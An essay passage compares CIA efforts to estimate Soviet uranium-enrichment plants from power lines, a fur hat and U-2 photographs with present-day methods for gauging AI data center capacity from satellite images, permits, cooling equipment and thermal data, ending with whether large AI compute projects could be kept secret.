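Outsiders could see some of this concealment. American analysts, who already suspected a nuclear site near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, noticed that by 1952 all the administrative centers in one area nearby had disappeared from a list the Soviet government published every year.

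### Measuring a uranium plant by its power lines

In August 1958 a CIA employee named Charles Reeves found a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room of the electrical grid in the Urals, the region that held several of the Soviet Union's main nuclear plants. A diagram of the grid was visible on the wall, with the names and meters taped over. Reeves had once worked in a similar control room in Boston. His colleague Henry Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the power supply of a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

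The CIA's economists instead estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted what ordinary customers used, and attributed the rest to nuclear plants. With this method, small errors in two large numbers can become a large error in the difference. Suppose a region generates 5,000 megawatts and its ordinary customers use 4,000. If one estimate is 5 percent too high and the other 5 percent too low, the estimate of the remaining 1,000 megawatts is off by 450.

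Reeves instead worked out which lines fed the plant and how much power they carried:

1. He recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the arrangement of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. It was unusual because it had 24 small generators.
2. He followed its lines across the diagram to other stations and checked the number of generators at each. British visitors had counted five at one station and eight at another in 1957, and the diagram matched.
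3. He filled in the rest from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken by unmanned balloons. The balloons' cameras had captured the strips that crews cleared through forests for power lines, and the width of a strip indicated how many lines ran along it.
4. The magazine had cropped out the lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals said that the first of them ran 102 miles "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk instead.
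5. He concluded that ten high-voltage lines supplied the plant, and he calculated the flow from the layout of the network and the output of the stations connected to it.

The work took about eight months and drew on 103 Soviet publications, by Reeves's own count. In April 1959 he estimated the supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what Oak Ridge used by then, after its postwar expansion. In July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk, and analysts who studied the pictures concluded that his estimate was about 10 percent high. That implied a load of around 910 megawatts, well within his margin of error. The CIA could not measure the load directly, so this figure was also an estimate.

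The result was impressive, but power use alone does not establish how much uranium a plant enriches. Lowenhaupt writes that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it uses, which is true of a diffusion plant only if its design and efficiency stay the same. American analysts knew how much electricity their own plants used for a given amount of enrichment, but a Soviet plant with leakier pumps or poorer barriers could use the same power and produce much less. Power use is an even weaker guide to a plutonium plant's output, because most of the electricity may go to pumping water, as it did at Hanford.

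Outsiders also could not tell what a plant was for from its electricity use. Reeves found that a secret site near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 megawatts, but he could not say why. The U-2 pictures showed a factory and storage site for nuclear weapons. According to Bukharin's list of closed cities, the site had also enriched uranium until the late 1950s, which may explain its large power supply.

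### A tailor and a fur hat

Two years earlier, the CIA had identified another enrichment plant, near Tomsk in Siberia, mostly from human sources. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* says the evidence was very thin at first. One source said local people joked that the town should be called "Atomsk", and another had a poor memory and seemed mentally ill. A German prisoner of war who had worked nearby as a tailor was more convincing. Over eight days in the spring of 1949, he had seen about 12,000 prisoners go to work in a fenced area, and his Russian supervisor told him the site would be an atomic plant.

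The CIA then obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on the outside of the hat, slightly enriched in uranium-235. The uranium contained no detectable uranium-236, which forms in reactors and nuclear explosions, so it had probably escaped from an enrichment plant. Lowenhaupt directed the U-2 to where the tailor had seen the prisoners, and on August 21, 1957, the plane photographed a nuclear complex of about 40 square miles.

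The photographs showed that the diffusion plant at Tomsk was about a sixth as large as Oak Ridge's, which then drew about 2,000 megawatts. If power rose in proportion to size, the Tomsk plant needed about 330 megawatts. The complex had its own power station, with an estimated capacity of 400 megawatts. The photographs could not show how long each part of the site had been running, which analysts had to know to estimate how much uranium it had produced. A former soldier who had helped build the site answered many of those questions the next spring.

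### How centrifuges removed the electrical clue

Gaseous diffusion was easy to detect because it used so much power. A plant needed thousands of pumped stages because each one could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a tall, narrow cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and pipes draw off the lighter gas separately. One machine can typically raise the ratio of lighter to heavier molecules by 20 percent or more, so the gas has to pass through far fewer stages. The cylinder turns in a vacuum on bearings with very little friction, so keeping it at full speed takes little electricity.

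Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far a plant enriches it. Gaseous diffusion uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and modern centrifuges about 50. A centrifuge plant with the same output therefore needs about a fiftieth of the power:

| Diffusion plant | Load (MW) | Centrifuge plant with the same output (MW) |
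|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, as estimated in 1959 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Portsmouth, average at full use | 2,055 | 41 |
| Paducah, at its later peak | 3,040 | 61 |

At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, Portsmouth's 18 billion kilowatt-hours a year would have provided about 7.2 million SWU. Centrifuges could do the same work with 360 million kilowatt-hours, an average load of 41 megawatts, which is less than a third of the capacity of one building at Abilene. For older diffusion plants that used more electricity per SWU, the equivalent centrifuge load would be even lower than the table's figure.

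Reeves could not have found an equivalent centrifuge plant with his method, because it would have drawn only 20 megawatts. His margin of error at Verkh-Neyvinsk was 150 megawatts, more than seven times that load. The Soviet Union soon started its first industrial centrifuge plant there, in the early 1960s. Anyone who kept converting the site's megawatts into uranium at the diffusion rate would have underestimated its output.

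A small weapons program is even harder to detect this way. Making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Modern centrifuges doing this work over a year would draw an average of 27 kilowatts, about a quarter of what one AI rack uses. Even machines a tenth as efficient would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket. International inspectors now wipe surfaces in and around nuclear sites and test the dust for enriched uranium, much as the CIA's laboratories tested the hat from Tomsk.

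## What outsiders can see at an AI campus

Anyone can use free online satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI campus, and local permits often show how much power it will need before there is a building. It is much harder to learn which chips are inside or what they compute.

### Cleared land

Epoch AI usually learns of a new campus from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and then looks for it in images. It first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, its researchers searched images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, because Amazon repeats a standard design, which makes each new site easier to recognize.

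Land clearing shows up well in images from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites. Each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters, which is too coarse to show a generator, but 300 acres of bare soil fill about 12,000 pixels. The images are free and frequent. Janosov uses them in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* to study how much vegetation construction has removed.

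Outsiders can tell from cleared land where a project is and roughly when it started, but not whether it will be a data center, because a warehouse site looks the same at this stage. Clearing can also begin years before a building is working. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first clearing at Google's Nebraska campus to November 2021 and the first working building to April 2024. Cleared land that is still empty can hint at later plans. Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth building at Omaha because Google has cleared enough land for both.

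### Permits and utility filings

Air permits are usually the most informative local records. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute, so a developer normally needs a permit for them. The application has to list the number of engines and the capacity of each, even if the company hides its name behind a subsidiary. It often also includes the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

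Backup generators often have enough combined capacity for the whole site's peak load, so an outsider can estimate a campus's power by adding up their capacities. Plans for one of the Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI. At 3 megawatts each, a common size, they could supply 714 megawatts. This method is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI campuses now install much less backup capacity than their peak load. At Abilene, an estimate based on the 360-megawatt gas plant would be 70 percent below the campus's planned size.

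Other filings provide some of the missing information. A tax agreement gave details of Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has reported large new loads that turned out to be data centers.

The information available to the public varies with state and local rules. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes these differences and suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for Colossus 2's turbines to get faster approval. Someone who searched only Tennessee's records would have found the computers but not the turbines that power them. Permits also show only what a company plans to do, and plans can change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, and a permit issued before then could not have shown the delay.

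### Foundations, steel and schedules

For a few months after workers pour a foundation, an overhead image can show the inside of a future data hall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that an analyst could use the foundation's layout to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Once the roof is on, only earlier images show that layout. After the foundation, builders add steel framing, roofing and wall panels, then cooling and electrical equipment, in a fairly predictable order, so one good image is usually enough to judge a project's progress.

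The report used this sequence to check announcements by Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman with 20 halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, which supported the claim. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the metal framing was only nearing completion in late August.

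The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The April 3 image was also taken 18 days before the announcement, though later images make it very unlikely that crews finished the frame in that time. The site was originally due to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the April update that included the doubtful milestone also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. An image from November 2025 showed roof work well advanced, which fits the new date much better.

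Outsiders' forecasts can be wrong too. In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted when five campuses would reach a gigawatt of facility capacity. The last column below shows facility power, calculated from Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power and its standard peak PUE assumptions.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1,000 MW | Estimated facility capacity now (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,240 |
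| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,740 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | 760 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1,150 |

Two of the five campuses are still short of a gigawatt, even assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case. Its forecast of Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the current estimate of 1.475 million. Satellite images are good evidence of what a company has already built, but a forecast also depends on how quickly the company will finish.

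### Substations and turbines in Memphis

American substations are easy to recognize from above. They look like gray slabs with rows of metal frames, transformers and cables, and they often cast sharp shadows. In China and the Emirates, the equipment is often indoors, so an analyst may have to look for the power lines coming out of a plain building.

The size of a substation's yard is a rough guide to its capacity. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image of xAI's first Memphis campus that marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later images showed a third, with a yard about as large as the 150-megawatt substation's. From the utility's published figure, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that the third substation could supply a similar amount. The utility's plan to deliver another 150 megawatts supports that inference.

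The campus's gas turbines caused a public dispute. The permit process covered 15, but aerial photographs taken on March 31, 2025, during a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, showed 35. The federation's report calls the extra turbines a clear violation. After complaints, xAI began removing them, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

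Turbines are fairly easy to count because large ones have round exhaust stacks and square air intakes, while backup generators look like rows of plain shipping containers. The evidence in this case came from an airplane, but the report argues that a good commercial satellite image would have worked too. A photograph can show how many turbines are on a site, but not how many are running or which legally need a permit.

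### Estimating power from cooling equipment

A large AI building usually needs cooling equipment outside, where satellites can photograph it. In images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, an analyst can count the fans on each unit. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space it takes up. It then uses two formulas:

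IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than computers, such as losses in power supplies. Some of a site's electricity turns into heat that the cooling system does not have to remove, so total cooling capacity should be between IT power and facility power. For a site with a peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead should be between 1 and 1.2.

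One building at Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

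The two results differ by less than 1 percent. But this checks only the cooling capacity, and the permit gives a water flow, which can be converted to heat only by assuming how much the water cools in the tower. With an overhead of 1.1, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply 191 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates just 79 megawatts for each Omaha building. Google has probably installed far more cooling than the computers need, perhaps as spare capacity, for humid summer days or for hotter chips in future. At Omaha, at least, the towers are a better guide to the most heat the building could remove than to the power its computers use.

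Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives Colossus 2 a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts of IT power. Since only 80 percent of estimates fall within that margin, about 20 of the 99 campuses in the database are probably further off. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the predictions have been between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of those values, so a test on new sites would be more convincing.

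Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. From above, both look like boxes with fans on top, but a cooling tower removes more heat per fan. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error of 30 percent would have looked reasonable.

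The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so estimates for Amazon campuses have to rely more on permits, company statements and chip numbers. These campuses include New Carlisle, the second-largest in the database.

An estimate is much stronger when it draws on several kinds of evidence. For Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists estimated about 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment alone, while the utility's announcements indicated 300.

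### Heat, vapor and exhaust

A finished building may stand idle for months while the owner waits for chips or power. Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show that the building has started operating. On cold or humid days, vapor condenses above a working cooling tower. Moving fans can also leave colored "ghosts" in an image, because many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment and the blades turn in between.

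Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. An unheated warehouse would warm up in the afternoon and cool down at night.

Free thermal images are too coarse for much of this work. A poster by HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded air quality research group, explored whether the Landsat 8 satellite could measure the temperature of data centers, using the QTS Atlanta 1 site as an example. Landsat's thermal sensor has pixels 100 meters wide, so one pixel can combine a roof, a row of chillers and part of a parking lot. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels, about 800 of which would cover the same area.

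Its owner, the British company SatVu, had earlier released a thermal image of an American data center in which active chillers and transformers stood out from dormant ones. The news report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes the site as a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines, like AI data centers, pack a large electrical load into a small area, so heat can show that a building is operating without showing whether it runs AI.

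SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images often show a campus starting up days or weeks before any announcement. That is plausible, but SatVu sells the images. It also says the service works regardless of weather, although thermal infrared does not pass through thick cloud. To estimate megawatts from surface temperature, an analyst would also need to know the airflow, because a chiller with fast fans can remove more heat than a hotter one with slow fans.

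Exhaust is useful mainly at campuses with their own gas turbines, because a campus that runs on grid power, such as New Carlisle, produces little exhaust except when its diesel generators are running. Satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that turbines produce, but their pixels are several kilometers wide. In an industrial district like the one around xAI's first Memphis site, a single pixel would also include pollution from traffic and other plants. Instruments on the ground or on a drone can get much closer to the source.

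People nearby can see and hear a data center without instruments. Huawei's largest, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, looks like a small European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that it gives off a low, permanent hum.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

China publishes much less about individual data centers than an American county does. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn from images when few permits are available. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI studied the campus.

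The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, while four complete buildings in the South and West zones have many. Because AI servers need so much cooling, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

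Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* next works out which of the four were running. In March 2026 one building in the South zone had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapor. By May its fans were moving and cars were parked in front. A second building, in the West zone, looked finished in August, and according to a September notice from the local government, it had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to start running in late December.

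Epoch AI reduced its figure from 286 megawatts to roughly 216 to account for empty racks, because about 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger district are reportedly occupied. Of the 216 megawatts, 170 are in the three buildings already running. The campus itself could be fuller or emptier than the district.

The researchers converted megawatts to computing capacity using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that a chip enters service four months after its sale. They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they put the whole campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

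Cottier and Bye put this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Using the latest estimate for Colossus 2 lowers it to 5.5 percent. Even the top of the range would be under a tenth. The main conclusion that Huawei's flagship campus is far behind the largest American one therefore holds despite the large uncertainty.

### Chips, users and purpose

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists' report replies that images can still be used to verify construction, identify equipment and roughly estimate capacity. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report's defense of satellite imagery is not fully independent of Epoch AI's.

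The reply largely concedes the point about chips, which matters for the Horinger estimate. Estimates of the campus's computing capacity span a factor of almost four. If errors in IT power follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's stated accuracy would imply a 90 percent range spanning a factor of only 2.4. Much of the remaining uncertainty presumably comes from the chips. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene has about 1,240. An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and assumed American chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

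Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 200-megawatt campus from a gigawatt one. However, it only estimates capacity, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips are in heavy use at a particular moment.

Outsiders often cannot tell who uses a campus. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret agreements. It lists Google DeepMind as Omaha's user but marks that as speculative. Even when the tenant is known, the building looks the same from above whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from the public.

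### How small a site can be before outsiders miss it

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a data center shrinks. It assumes roughly a kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Power | Typical cooling equipment | Why it does or does not stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
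| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

They relied on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Epoch AI, by contrast, warns that its own database may be missing many sites under 100 megawatts. One reason for the difference is that recognizing a data center in a picture of the right place is much easier than searching a whole country for one. A program that wrongly flags one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide.

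Electricity records are similarly ambiguous. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and Bitcoin mines have steady loads too, and anyone trying to hide an AI data center could claim to be running one of these. The federal government has identified 137 Bitcoin mines in the United States, with an estimated capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that satellite and aerial images are especially useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could use suppliers' records to locate data centers, which need many specialized parts besides chips. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could work even if a country split its computing among many small sites.

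Epoch AI's coverage gives some idea of how much is missing. Its database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, covering about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) put the share at 26 percent at the end of March. The share reached 44 percent across 86 sites in September and 46 percent on December 3. The latest figure has a wide margin of error, partly because it depends on an estimate of all the AI chips in the world.

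The other half may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI mostly limits the database to campuses that started operating in 2024 or later, and its researchers have to study each one individually. But coverage is weaker where records are scarce. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

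### Are AI campuses harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project?

Epoch AI believes gigawatt AI campuses are difficult to hide, for two reasons. Thousands of workers from several organizations build each one, and it is hard to vet them all. The cooling equipment is also large enough to identify from space.

AI campuses are harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project plants were because each worker can reach the public more easily, not because there are more workers. Hanford alone had about seven times as many builders at its peak as Abilene. But a pipefitter at K-25 who wanted to publicize the plant needed an editor willing to ignore the censors, while one at Abilene needs only a phone. An AI company can dismiss a worker who posts photographs, but it can't ask every newspaper in the country not to print them.

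Physical size does not explain the difference either, since K-25's main building had more floor space than all of Abilene's buildings combined. If the Army built K-25 today, a student could find it in free Sentinel-2 satellite images, where each side of its U would cover roughly 75 by 12 pixels. In 1943, a campus at Abilene would have been as far out of range of enemy aircraft as K-25 was.

Satellites, more than anything about AI, make the existence of a very large plant hard to hide. Commercial satellites now give small research groups the kind of view that the CIA needed U-2 spy planes to get of Soviet enrichment plants.

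Permits mostly give outsiders earlier notice and more detail. Epoch AI had few official records for Horinger but still estimated the power of the operating buildings, though it was less sure what Huawei would build next. A government with a secret AI project could exempt it from public permitting, much as the Army took over land in Tennessee without telling the governor what it was for. Neighbors and utility engineers would still know that something large was being built, but outsiders abroad would have to notice the construction themselves.

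Publicity may matter more for finding AI campuses than Epoch AI suggests. Companies announce campuses to attract customers and investors, and Elon Musk has posted about both Colossus sites on social media, so researchers usually know which county to search. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Researchers would probably still find an unannounced gigawatt campus, because so few construction projects need that much electrical and cooling equipment, but the search could take much longer.

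An operator trying to hide could also make its buildings harder to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out. Records of chip sales only loosely limit how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of about 20 million AI chips, on the order of a million have no traceable owner. Those chips are probably spread among many buyers, but in principle they would be enough for a campus comparable to today's largest.

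Epoch AI is therefore right about the existence and approximate size of a gigawatt campus, mainly because companies are building it now. Its purpose is still as easy to hide as Oak Ridge's was. Anyone can look up roughly how much power Colossus 2 uses, but not what its chips are used for. A government that wanted a secret AI project could take over part of an existing campus instead of hiding a new one, without changing anything visible from above.
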